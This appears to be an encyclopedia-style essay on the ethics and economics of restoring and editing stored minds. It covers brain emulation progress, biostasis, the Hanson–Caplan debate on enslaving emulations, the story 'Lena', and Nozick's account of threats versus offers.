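# Conditional restoration and editing of stored minds by archive custodians

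## Stored minds and the people who keep them

A stored mind is data from which someone could run a particular mind, at a time when no copy of that mind is running. The idea comes mostly from proposals for mind uploading, in which engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings on a computer. The data would do nothing until somebody supplied a machine and chose to start it. Before then, the person could not speak, leave, pay or sue.

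The *depositor* is the person whose mind is in storage, as they were at the moment of copying. The *custodian* is whoever has practical control over the stored mind, with or without a right to it. *Restoration* means running the mind again, in a computer or in a body. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a mind at one moment, and a person may have several. A *restoration directive* is a set of instructions that a depositor leaves about who may restore them, when, and on what terms.

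*Conditional restoration* is restoration on terms that the custodian sets and the stored mind, or somebody else, has to accept. Suppose an archive holds the only copy of an engineer who died forty years ago, and offers to run her if she will work for it for ten years. She can't answer while she is a file, so the archive must either run her long enough to ask or find a relative who will agree for her. *Pre-restoration editing* means changing a stored mind's memories, preferences or dispositions before running it. The same archive might delete the engineer's memory of having sued it and make her a little more willing to take orders before starting her up.

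As of late 2026, nobody can restore or edit a stored human mind. How far off these abilities are depends on what the custodian holds, which could be a brain scan ready to run as an emulation, a preserved brain awaiting scanning or repair, or the saved parameters and memory of an AI system.

### Brain emulations

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation can match the brain's outputs by any means that work, while an emulation must match them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory trace or report that there is none.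 The distinction matters for custodians because a company that runs a convincing chatbot trained on a grandmother's diary does not have her mind, though it may have some influence over her grandchildren.

To build an emulation, researchers need a map of the brain's wiring (a connectome), recordings of its activity, and a model that combines them. The maps are furthest along. In September 2026 Google researchers and their partners published the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the largest such map so far by number of neurons, but add that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses, the contacts between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre,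 or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of 2025, people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording is further behind, and by then no team had simultaneously recorded more than 90% of the individual neurons in any animal.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the best-known attempt to control a virtual body with a connectome. An event in a virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and sends instructions like "turn" or "feed" to controllers with fly movements already built in. The body's movement changes what it senses, and the loop repeats. The company concedes that learning, plasticity and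 hormonal changes are largely missing.

Its chief executive had nonetheless announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The rebuttal *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that replacing the brain model with a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. That seems to rule out the word "upload", but it doesn't discredit the brain model itself, which other researchers had published in 2024. They tested it by switching on particular neurons in living flies, which confirmed some of its predictions but not others.

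*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a Brain Be Run from a Map of Its Connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what was measured in that model from what was assumed. The map shows which neurons connect to which, and how many times. The chemical type of each synapse is a guess from another model. Firing thresholds and time constants are the same for every neuron, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. If a human scan had gaps like these, whoever restored the person would have to fill them, and those choices could affect how the person feels and reacts. That is an inference from flies to people, but it suggests that a custodian might shape a mind without intending to edit it.

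Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away". MIT's McGovern Institute quotes one neuroscientist who thinks a wiring diagram alone holds too little information to simulate a brain, and another, Ila Fiete, who thinks transferring consciousness could be possible.

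### Preserved brains

Preserved brains already have custodians. Biostasis organisations keep the bodies or brains of people who hoped that later technology would bring them back. Cryonics, which relies on cold, is the most familiar form of biostasis. Whatever remains of the person is in the tissue, so a preserved brain is a stored mind only in an extended sense, and only if the tissue still holds the information that matters.

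One approach is vitrification, which means cooling the brain so that it turns to glass instead of forming ice. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdas and colleagues, 2026) reports short-term recovery of the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, after vitrification of brain slices and of whole brains in place. Their university's account, FAU's *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026), gives the temperature as −130 °C. This is a real advance on earlier methods, which tore the network of cells apart, but it is still far from reviving a mouse with its memories intact.

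The other approach uses chemical fixatives to lock the brain's structure in place, without trying to keep the tissue alive. The company Nectome offers this to people after legal death. It claims in its announcement, *Less Dead*, that the protocol can preserve every synapse and that the result is stable for hundreds of years in the cold. The supporting evidence comes from pigs. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* summarises the 2026 preprint and notes that it has not yet been peer reviewed. Even if the images are as good as the company says, they show only that the structure survived, and nobody has yet read a person's memories from a brain preserved this way.

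In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 practitioners to answer a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. On average, they gave emulation a 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive someone preserved in 2025 or earlier. They gave repair by molecular nanotechnology a 53% chance and more conventional cell repair 23%. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people who chose to work on the problem are likely to be more optimistic than scientists at large.

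Unlike a file, a preserved brain exists in only one copy, which matters for custody. The scanning methods that reach individual synapses destroy the brain by cutting it into ultrathin slices. A depositor whose brain is preserved would therefore have no backup until it was scanned, and would then become data that anyone with access could copy.

### Saved AI systems

Developers routinely store and restart AI systems. Training an AI model adjusts a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it responds. Developers save those numbers to files, copy them, load them onto many machines at once, and can load them again long after shutting a system down. They also change the numbers through further training. Many systems also have a separate memory made up of notes or records of past conversations. Developers can already do to these files everything that a custodian might one day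 do to an uploaded engineer.

Whether anyone is there for it to happen to is in dispute. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, among them researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to count only those whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. The median respondent put the probability that such minds are possible in principle at 90%. For their actual creation, the medians were:

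| By the end of | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds likely or important, so these figures may be too high. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely to support experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. They also expected companies to produce most digital minds in the first decade, assuming the first one is a machine-learning system built by 2040. If they are right, the first custodians of a stored mind capable of experience may be firms that also own the data centres.

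The vocabulary of deposit fits AI awkwardly because nobody deposited anything. It is also unclear whether the particular mind would be the parameters alone or the parameters together with one history of conversations. This determines whether a company that keeps the parameters but erases the conversations has preserved someone or lost them. If copies of the same parameters are running elsewhere, it isn't obvious that anything is in storage at all.

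### Holding, owning and running

An archive can "have" someone's mind in several senses. Possession is holding the data or the tissue. Legal title is a right to it that a court would enforce. The ability to run a mind takes software, know-how and hardware. In the web edition of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the hardware for a human brain would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 exaflops, which is 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations a second.

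One party can have a stored mind's data, legal title to it, or the means to run it without having the other two. A storage company might hold the disks of a bankrupt clinic's patients with no title to them and no machines to run them. If the law allows stored minds to be owned, a daughter might inherit title to one, or a trust of the kind cryonics customers use might hold it, without having a copy. A computing firm might be able to run any scan it receives but possess none. Thieves might have both the data and the machines but no title, and they would still be custodians, because a custodian is whoever controls the stored mind.

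Restoring a stored mind requires both its data and the means to run it. Anyone who controls one of these can block restoration, provided nobody else has a substitute. Legal ownership alone doesn't let someone restore a mind or block its restoration, unless a court can enforce it against whoever holds the disks. When a developer publishes an AI model's parameters, so many people have copies that no single holder can prevent its restoration, unlike the custodian of a single preserved brain.

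Possession can be split further, with an archive keeping the scan and a contractor keeping the model that runs. The raw images of a human brain at synaptic resolution would fill between 1 and 2.8 zettabytes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, whose two editions give different figures. That is very roughly a million times the memory they estimate for running the finished model, so the contractor's copy would be far easier to carry off.

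### Whether the restored person is the depositor

The working assumption in what follows, which is contested, is that a restored mind continues the depositor's life, so the engineer who wakes is the woman who died. McKenzie and colleagues asked their 22 practitioners to imagine an optimal emulation of themselves, or of someone they knew who had signed up for biostasis. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards expecting revival with continuity of experience, including 13 (59%) who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23%) at least leaned against, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival, and one was unsure. The group was small and had an unusual stake in the answer. Philosophers are more evenly split on the related puzzle of a teleporter that destroys you and builds a duplicate. In a survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 40.1% called it death and 35.2% survival.

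Restoring a stored mind wouldn't settle whether the depositor had survived. One practitioner remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would still be enthusiastic about it. Its claim to have survived would therefore be evidence only of what the depositor already believed.

Multiple checkpoints make a custodian's decisions harder. Some proponents of emulation hold that if a custodian runs two copies of a mind, each immediately becomes a distinct person, and ending either is a death. Others think that identity lies mainly in memories, and that deleting a copy may be permissible as long as the memories persist.

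If the restored mind is instead a new person with the depositor's memories and character, then the engineer's death was final. An archive that never runs her file does not deprive her of years she could have lived, though it may still go against her wishes, as ignoring a will does. A depositor who held this view would have less to fear from a threat to leave her file unrun, though the threat might move her daughter just as much. Editing the file would be more like choosing which person to create than injuring someone who already exists. Even if restoration does bring back the same person, a custodian who edited the file enough would presumably end up with someone else.

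But custodians can still wrong a restored mind under the successor view. If the engineer promised ten years of labour while she was alive, her successor wakes up held to a promise that someone else made. Once the successor is running, threatening to hurt it or switch it off is threatening a person, whether or not that person is the engineer.

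## Why holding the only copy gives power over a person

If the archive wants ten years of work from the dead engineer, somebody has to agree to it. That could be the engineer before she died, her daughter, a temporary run of the engineer, or the engineer after the archive has permanently revived her. The archive can ask more than one of them.

### Terms agreed at deposit

While she is alive, the engineer can compare archives, hire a lawyer and go home without signing. She will probably never be in a better position to negotiate. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) explains why a sensible person might still agree to start a new life in debt. In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who has already been uploaded. The copy would need a brain and a body, and could borrow the price of both. If the lawyer expects the copy to earn more than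 the minimum it needs for a tolerable life, she may decide that its life would be worth living even with the repayments. For example, if the copy would earn 100 a year and need 70, she might accept any loan with repayments of less than 30 a year.

The engineer has a harder decision than the lawyer. She has to guess wages and hardware prices decades ahead, and once she is a file, she can't enforce the contract or object if the archive changes hands or goes bankrupt. Unless someone outside the archive can enforce it, the contract binds her much more tightly than it binds the archive.

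A depositor could also set terms of her own. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (LoadBear, 2015), a story written as software documentation, imagines a cryonics patient, scanned in 2037, who lets anyone download and run his mind on certain terms. These include a reasonable chance to pay off the debt for running him, uncensored contact with at least one outside body from a list, and no torture. Nobody may roll him back to an earlier state without his consent, or edit him without either his consent or a recognised third party's confirmation that the edit is necessary. Every copy promises to cooperate on these terms. LoadBear admits that a host could ignore the terms, and could slow a copy down or delete it. The scheme relies on hosts wanting a willing worker and fearing prosecution, so it would give little protection against a custodian who wanted a secret or a signature.

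### Demands on third parties

The archive can pressure the engineer's daughter without ever running the engineer. It can tell the daughter that the file will stay on the shelf until she pays, drops a lawsuit, or votes her shares as the archive wants. The daughter has money and legal standing, and unlike her stored mother, she is awake to worry about the threat. She may also have no way of checking that the file is intact.

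The archive could extort another copy of the engineer. Suppose her checkpoint from age forty is already running, and the archive has the only one from age sixty. The younger copy might pay a great deal to free someone she regards as herself. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls all the copies of one original human a clan, and expects clan members to trust each other more than families or identical twins do today. If he is right, clans might be unusually easy to extort, though that is an inference from his scenario.

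### The trial run

To ask the engineer herself, the archive loads a copy of her file into a computer and simulates enough of an environment for the copy to hear and answer. Then the archive explains the terms. If she agrees, the archive leaves her running and puts her to work. If she refuses, it shuts her down without saving anything and starts again from the same file.

Assume that each fresh run accepts with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that all sixty runs refuse is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%. The chance of at least one acceptance is therefore

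1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.954,

or about 95%. On average the archive would need twenty runs, and fourteen would give it a better than even chance. A more stubborn engineer, who accepts 1% of the time, only raises the number of runs needed for 95% to 299. Nor would this take long. Hanson's book uses "kilo-em" for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, and at that speed sixty conversations of an hour each would take under four minutes.

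The refusals leave no trace in the run that accepts because each run forms its memories in its own working state, which the archive discards at shutdown. The file never changes, so the sixtieth run starts from the same data as the first. Her last memory is of whatever happened before the scan, and she is hearing the terms for the first time. She might guess that other runs came before her, but she could not work out how many from memory, though the archive's logs could show the number if it kept any.

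Her "yes" is therefore poor evidence of what she wants. Someone who gives in at the sixtieth request normally remembers the other fifty-nine and can tell a court that the archive wore her down. This woman remembers only the last request, and the archive can produce a genuine recording of her calmly agreeing after hearing the terms once. Anyone who saw all sixty recordings would conclude that she nearly always says no.

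Independence is a strong assumption. A digital program with the same starting data, inputs and random numbers does the same thing every time, so sixty identical runs would produce the same answer sixty times. The 5% would then describe the archive's uncertainty about her answer, and asking again would not help. Her answers can differ only if something varies between runs, such as random noise in the emulation or the interviewer's wording.

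In an intermediate case, suppose the archive thinks it equally likely that she would never accept and that she would accept 10% of the time. The average is still 5%, but sixty runs now give the archive only about a 50% chance of getting at least one acceptance, because repeated runs don't help if she would never accept. A settled refusal therefore protects her much better than strong reluctance, and LoadBear's promise is in effect an attempt to make every copy give the same answer.

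The custodian can learn from one run to the next, even though she can't. If she has a 5% chance of agreeing in the first run, and each refusal teaches the custodian enough to raise that chance by one percentage point, there is a 96% chance that she agrees at least once in twenty runs. Predictability can hurt her too. Suppose she always gives the same answer to the same offer, and the most service she would accept is somewhere between 0 and 63 years. The custodian could offer 32 years, then 16 or 48 depending on her answer, and keep halving the range. Six runs would find her limit to the year. People can usually haggle because neither side knows how far the other will go, but this custodian would know her limit before the official negotiation began.

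The ideas behind parts of this procedure are decades old. Hanson's 1994 article mentions that someone could combine drugs or even torture with "the ability to rerun experiments from identical starting points". He doesn't advocate this, and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) examines groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. In passages that Hanson quotes in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Shulman proposes testing copies for loyalty in staged situations, and replacing each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state, so that the copies' values can't drift. Shulman has consenting members in mind, but a custodian could use the same methods on someone who had never consented.

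Staged situations also weaken the engineer's seemingly best reply, which is to say yes and break her word later. Hanson expects emulations to sometimes enter simulations they can't tell from reality, and therefore to suspect a test in any unusual situation and behave especially loyally. If so, finding a door unlocked would give the engineer reason to suspect a test and keep her word.

### A bill after revival

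The archive could instead revive the engineer unconditionally and bill her afterwards. She could then argue, and perhaps hire a lawyer. But she would be running on the archive's hardware, so the archive could slow her, pause her, cut her off from her daughter or switch her off. Hanson writes of a copy that runs out of money and has to be "evicted" from its brain and body, whereas a human tenant who falls behind on the rent loses only the flat.

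The archive may also control everything the engineer sees. The blog Cold Takes notes that whoever sets up a virtual environment for digital people could keep control of it for a long time, for example by building in software that resets the environment and the people in it. An archive that did this to the engineer could erase both the dispute and her memory of it.

She might not be able to pay. Marinotti and Lubin (2021), in a legal commentary on the television series *Upload*, describe uploads who are not allowed to work, make contracts or directly earn money, and whose scans are property. Under rules like those, the archive would bill her family, so it would again be making demands on third parties.

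The custodian's power over the engineer grows after she is restored, because she has more to lose. On her first day, she has little that isn't also in the archived file. After a year, she has friends, half-finished work and twelve months of memories. She would lose all of this if the archive stopped her and later restarted the original. To escape, she would need a copy of her current state on a machine controlled by someone other than the archive. She has more to lose whether the bill is a threat or only an invoice, which depends on the baseline.

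### What makes the custodian stronger or weaker

If only one copy of the engineer exists, she either runs on the archive's terms or doesn't run at all. If a second archive has a copy and can run it, she could run on that archive's terms instead. Suppose restoring her costs $100,000 and her daughter would pay up to $1 million. A sole custodian can charge up to $1 million, while competition between two archives that don't collude should push the price down towards $100,000.

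But each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Hanson warns that pirates who stole just one copy of an upload could duplicate it millions of times and use torture to force the duplicates to work. Extra copies therefore weaken a custodian's power to withhold the engineer, but they don't weaken its power to mistreat her unless no single party can run any of the copies alone.

When revival is expensive, the engineer needs a backer as well as a copy, and the backer will want the money back. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2000) argued that running uploads would become profitable well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves without destroying the brain, so most of the first uploads would be corporate projects. Another post from that month, *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, raises the question of what would happen if the first upload were a cryonics patient who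 was legally dead. The company could keep its uploads from talking to ordinary people, and customers would see only useful software. When revival is cheap, a charity or the daughter could pay for it, but whoever holds the engineer's data could also afford sixty trial runs, so low costs help her mainly if the holder is friendly.

In ordinary bargaining, the side that suffers more from waiting tends to settle for less. A stored mind doesn't feel delay, so forty years on a shelf would seem the same to the engineer as one night. This would give her a strong position if she could negotiate while stored, but she can hold out for something only while she is running, when she feels time again. While she is stored, the delay hurts her daughter, who is getting older, and the custodian, who is paying for storage and getting no work.

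Waiting also puts the engineer at risk, even if she can't feel it. If the archive has a 1% chance each year of losing her file, the chance that it lasts forty years is only about 67%. Once she is running, the custodian can also control how fast she runs. At a thousand times human speed, it could put her through a month of solitary confinement to change her answer and wait only about 43 minutes.

A custodian can end up with the only copy without seeking it, if a catastrophe destroys the others. Suppose the engineer left copies with three archives to avoid dying, and each archive has an independent 10% chance of losing its copy over a century. The chance of losing all three is 0.1%. The chance that exactly one survives is 3 × 0.9 × 0.1<sup>2</sup>, or 2.7%, so she is 27 times as likely to end up with a single custodian as with none.

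Real disasters wouldn't strike the archives independently. A war that destroyed two of them might also wreck the courts, the ownership records, and the rival firms that could have run her. The surviving archive could gain power over her even if all three of her contracts were fair when she signed them and nobody there had planned it, although its managers would have a financial reason not to help rescue the other copies.

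### Whether custodians would enslave the minds they control

A custodian who can force terms on someone may not want to. The fullest argument about what controllers of emulations would do was between Hanson and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan in 2016, after Hanson published *The Age of Em*. The book assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", have become cheap, and uses standard economics to predict how they would live. Both men were discussing a large workforce of running ems, so applying their arguments to an archive with one dead engineer is an inference.

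Caplan (2016) thinks that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. In his view, sympathy evolved to help humans cooperate with each other and wouldn't extend to software, and laws would reflect that. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, so self-interest would lead them to pick docile people. The only selfish reason he sees to treat a worker better than a slave is that employers don't know how much the worker can do, and he thinks copying would remove that reason. An employer could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then threaten every other copy with horrible pain for achieving less. As the em economy grew, kindness would cost more and more, and docile ems wouldn't rebel. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans and no loss to anyone else.

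Hanson replied by going through the economics of slavery. *The Future of Slavery* argues that the rights to control a person's pain, actions and income are separate, and that owners have combined them in four main ways. The last column of the table applies each combination to the engineer.

| Arrangement | How it works | The archived engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner decides what the worker does and uses threats of pain to force particular tasks | The archive sets her work, keeps her earnings and hurts her if she slows down |
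| Mixed control | The worker decides many details, rarely suffers pain, and keeps some income or status | She runs her own project and saves towards buying her freedom |
| Debt | The worker pays off a loan but mostly chooses their own job, location and living arrangements | She works for whomever she likes and repays the cost of revival |
| Ransom | The person or their associates buy the rights back, often with borrowed money | Her daughter pays, or a bank lends her the price |

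Hanson says full control suited galleys, mines and plantations, where an overseer could force workers to do specific things they disliked. Most em jobs would be complex, and full control would waste the worker's motivation and invite sabotage. Debt "should be good enough" for the rest. He concedes that some jobs would favour full control if the law permitted it, and that copies of a single enslaved em could fill all of them.

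Hanson and Caplan disagree most directly about whether fear produces good work. Hanson argues in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour, and that nobody motivates the few hundred most productive people alive by torturing them. Caplan replies in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that the research behind this claim concerns workers who are free to quit. His counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, where Stalin's scientists couldn't leave, worked in fear of death and built the bomb quickly. Caplan admits that this is only one example. The scientists also had stolen American designs and may have believed in what they were doing, so the example shows that people can do brilliant work in terror, but not that terror caused it.

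Caplan also argues that past slave owners offered rewards as well as punishments because they didn't know exactly what each slave could do. An owner who threatens to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of his slaves. If he knew each slave's limits, he could set harsh but achievable demands and would rarely have to carry out the threat. Copying would supply much of that knowledge for work that is easy to measure. It would supply less for engineering design, because dozens of frightened copies might all miss an idea that a relaxed one would have had, and the employer would never find out.

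Hanson also argues that enslaving ems would bring little profit, because competition between copies would push wages down to near the cost of hardware. If an em produces 101 a year and costs 100 to run, its owner gains at most 1, and has to pay for guards out of that. The argument is sound for a crowded labour market, but it doesn't apply to an engineer with rare knowledge. It also doesn't apply to a custodian who wants her vote, her passwords or her daughter's money, since the value of these doesn't depend on the going wage.

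His historical argument is weaker. He says slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, making up about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen, in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), complains that some of the review's statements "are simply wrong". The 10% figure is far too low for the South. The 1860 census counted nearly four million enslaved people, roughly a third of the population of the slave states, so slavery could be very common where it was legal and profitable.

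Sympathy is harder to test. Caplan predicts in *Robin's Turing Test* that people would treat ems much as they treat video-game characters, which is worse than they treat other mammals. Hanson responds in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned expect decent treatment or someone has killed them against their will. This is a good argument about living volunteers in their prime, but a much weaker one about people already in an archive. The engineer is dead, nobody needs her cooperation to scan or run her, and whatever she expected when she signed may have nothing to do with how people feel about ems forty years later. Hanson himself suggested in 1994 that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients.

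Hanson also wrote in 1994 that investors would look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. That sounds rather like Caplan's selection for docility. By 2016 Hanson was arguing that the most productive people aren't robot-like, and in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* he noted that Caplan had given no citations and asked for some. In *My Caplan Turing Test* (2016), Hanson tried to state Caplan's view for him. He suggested that it would predict robot-like ems only with an added premise, such as a human passion for domination strong enough to force docility on ems even if that reduced output. Caplan replied that the reason was simpler: docile slaves are more profitable, because their owners needn't spend anything on frightening them.

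Hanson seems to have the better case on the economics of most jobs, but that gives a depositor limited comfort. Even if Caplan is wrong that most ems will be slaves, a single bad custodian could enslave the engineer. The debt arrangement also assumes that she can leave. Hanson himself says that the harder it is for a worker to change jobs, the more the worker resembles a slave. If her creditor runs the only machine she can live on, her debt works much like mixed control, and the creditor can switch to full control at any time.

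### Cooperation by deception in "Lena"

Caplan and Hanson argue mostly about pain and pay, but "Lena", a short story by qntm, adds lying as a means of control. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first runnable scan of a human brain, that of a researcher named Miguel Acevedo, whose copies do routine work all over the world. Most other scans in the story wake up in terror, and operators use unpleasant procedures to make them cooperate. Acevedo's wakes up excited because he had been looking forward to being an upload, so operators mainly have to manage what he believes. By restarting him repeatedly from the same file, they have found the best date to tell him it is. An earlier date makes him suspicious because his surroundings are too good for it, and a later one makes him ask what has happened to the world.

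This is the trial run again, with the date as the variable. The operators don't need to threaten this mind or offer it anything, because each new run starts with the same hopes and no memory of how earlier runs ended. The article describes this in the flat tone of a product manual.

qntm's story "Lena" is fiction, not evidence of how emulations would behave. qntm later published a post called "'Lena' Isn't about Uploading", and *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (vm70, 2023) agrees with qntm's account of the story's themes. But the trick in the story requires only a saved starting point and a mind with no outside source of information, and a custodian with the only copy would control both that starting point and what the mind could learn.

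## Threats, offers and exploitation

The wording of a custodian's proposal doesn't settle whether it is a threat or an offer. "Work for me for ten years and I will revive you" sounds like a job offer, but it has the same structure as "your money or your life", since both make what the speaker does next depend on what the listener does first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that even "your money or your life" could come from a drug company selling a cure. Whether the proposal is a threat or an offer affects what the engineer owes afterwards. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that coercion undermines consent, so if the archive threatened her, she may owe it nothing even though she said yes.

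### Nozick's two baselines

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. On his account, roughly, the archive coerces the engineer if it tries to keep her from refusing by telling her that it will respond to a refusal in a way that makes refusing less attractive than agreeing. She must also believe it and agree partly to avoid that response.

That description fits plenty of ordinary commerce, so Nozick also needed a way to tell threats from offers. The usual method is to split the proposal in two. If the engineer agrees, the archive will run her, and if she refuses, it will leave her in storage. She prefers to be run, so the proposal is a threat if staying in storage would leave her worse off than some baseline. A mugger threatens his victim because she would normally keep both her money and her health. A travel agent who says "pay or no holiday"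 is making an offer, since the customer wouldn't normally get a free holiday.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for reasons unconnected with the slave's behaviour. One day he promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave or own him. When the two baselines give different results, Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers a life without beatings, so the owner is threatening him.

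Under Nozick's rule, the baseline is sometimes what usually happens rather than what ought to happen. Suppose a drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now refuses to sell unless the addict also beats somebody up. Perhaps the dealer ought to sell him nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so under the rule the new demand is a threat.

The example closest to a stored mind is a drowning man whose only possible rescuer names a price. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that the rescuer is making a threat if people normally save those who are drowning, and an offer if people normally let them drown. If people have a duty to make easy rescues for nothing, then judged against a moral baseline, meaning what people ought to do, the proposal is a threat whatever they normally do. The first custodians able to restore anybody would have no normal practice,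 so whether their conditions were threats or offers would probably have to be settled by moral argument more often than in drowning cases.

### Four custodians

Suppose four custodians each tell the engineer that she can work for ten years or stay in storage. The table applies both baselines to each custodian's proposal.

| Custodian | Compared with what would normally happen | Compared with what ought to happen |
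|---|---|---|
| An archive that took payment in advance to restore her | Threat, if archives usually keep such promises | Threat |
| A stranger who finds an abandoned archive | Offer | Offer, unless he has a duty to revive her for nothing |
| A thief | Threat, if the archive he robbed was going to revive her | Threat, if that archive would have revived her or had a duty to |
| A custodian who destroyed the other copies | Threat if the comparison starts before the destruction and someone else would have revived her; offer if it starts afterwards | Threat, if he had no right to destroy them and someone else would have revived her |

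On the first baseline, the prepaid archive's proposal would count as an offer only if breaking such promises had become common. Suppose that by the time revival is possible, most archives demand labour from people who have already paid. The engineer would then expect to stay in storage, and the archive's proposal would look like an improvement, just as the slave owner's did. Archives shouldn't be able to turn a threat into an offer by routinely breaking their promises, so the moral baseline gives the better answer here. Nozick's rule gives the same answer, because the engineer would prefer the archive to keep its word.

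A prior promise of revival gives her a claim to it even if nobody has a general duty to revive stored minds. She may also have lost something by relying on the promise, if she could have spent the money at another archive. A contract that promises only storage gives her no claim to revival. If the contract promises revival once her fund can cover it, and the fund holds $60,000 when revival costs $100,000, an archive that asks her to work off the missing $40,000 is making an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* leaves open whether breaking a mere promise, as opposed to a contract, would violate her rights in the way that some accounts of coercion require.

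The finder has made no promise to revive the woman whose file he holds. Without him, it would have stayed on the shelf until the disks failed, so his conditional proposal to revive her is an offer rather than a threat, unless he has a duty to rescue her. Reviving her demands much more of him than pulling someone into a boat, because she will need hardware for as long as she lives. He may well deserve a reward, as salvage law gives people who save ships. But he could give a copy of her file to her daughter or a charity for almost nothing, and a duty to do that would be much easier to defend than a duty to revive her.

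The thief's proposal, "work or stay in storage", is a threat if the archive he robbed was about to revive her, because he would be keeping from her what she would otherwise have had. If the archive was never going to revive her and had no duty to, the proposal leaves her no worse off than if he had never taken the disks, and returning them would only put her back in storage. He has still wronged the archive, and perhaps her. "Work or I delete you" would be a threat on either baseline.

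Whether the custodian who destroyed the other copies is making the engineer a threat or an offer depends on when we assess her alternatives. By the time he speaks to her, nobody else can revive her, so he seems to be offering her a way out. The day before he destroyed the copies, a second archive would have revived her on decent terms. It would be odd if he could make his proposal morally better by first removing her alternatives, so we should assess them as they stood before he interfered. This is less clear if the copies were his own spare backups and he had no duty to keep them.

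Asking her can also change the baseline. If the finder runs her to ask the question, "Refuse and I'll switch you off" is addressed to a woman who is awake, and people who are awake normally expect to go on living. He could reply that he would only be putting her back where he found her. That reply is stronger if he saves her current state when he stops her than if he discards it, as the archive did in the sixty trial runs.

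Some unwelcome announcements are only warnings. Nozick discusses an employer who says the factory will close if the workers elect a union. This is a warning if the employer would close it anyway and is only informing them, but a threat if it chose to close in order to frighten them. The same distinction applies to the archive that revives the engineer first and bills her later. An archive that can't pay for her hardware unless she earns something may be warning her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats cutting off an ordinary customer who doesn't pay for electricity as normal commerce. But that customer can light a candle, while the engineer can't think at all without power, so an archive with plenty of money couldn't defend itself simply by citing the practice of utility companies.

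### Rivals to Nozick's account

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) tries to explain the slave case without relying on what the owner ought to do. He thinks coercion is wrong, other things being equal, because it undermines freedom. If we had to settle everyone's rights before we could call anything coercive, the charge of coercion would add little to the argument. So he grants that the slave owner is making an offer, but argues that an offer is coercive when the recipient would strongly prefer to have started from another feasible situation and the person making the offer is actively preventing that.

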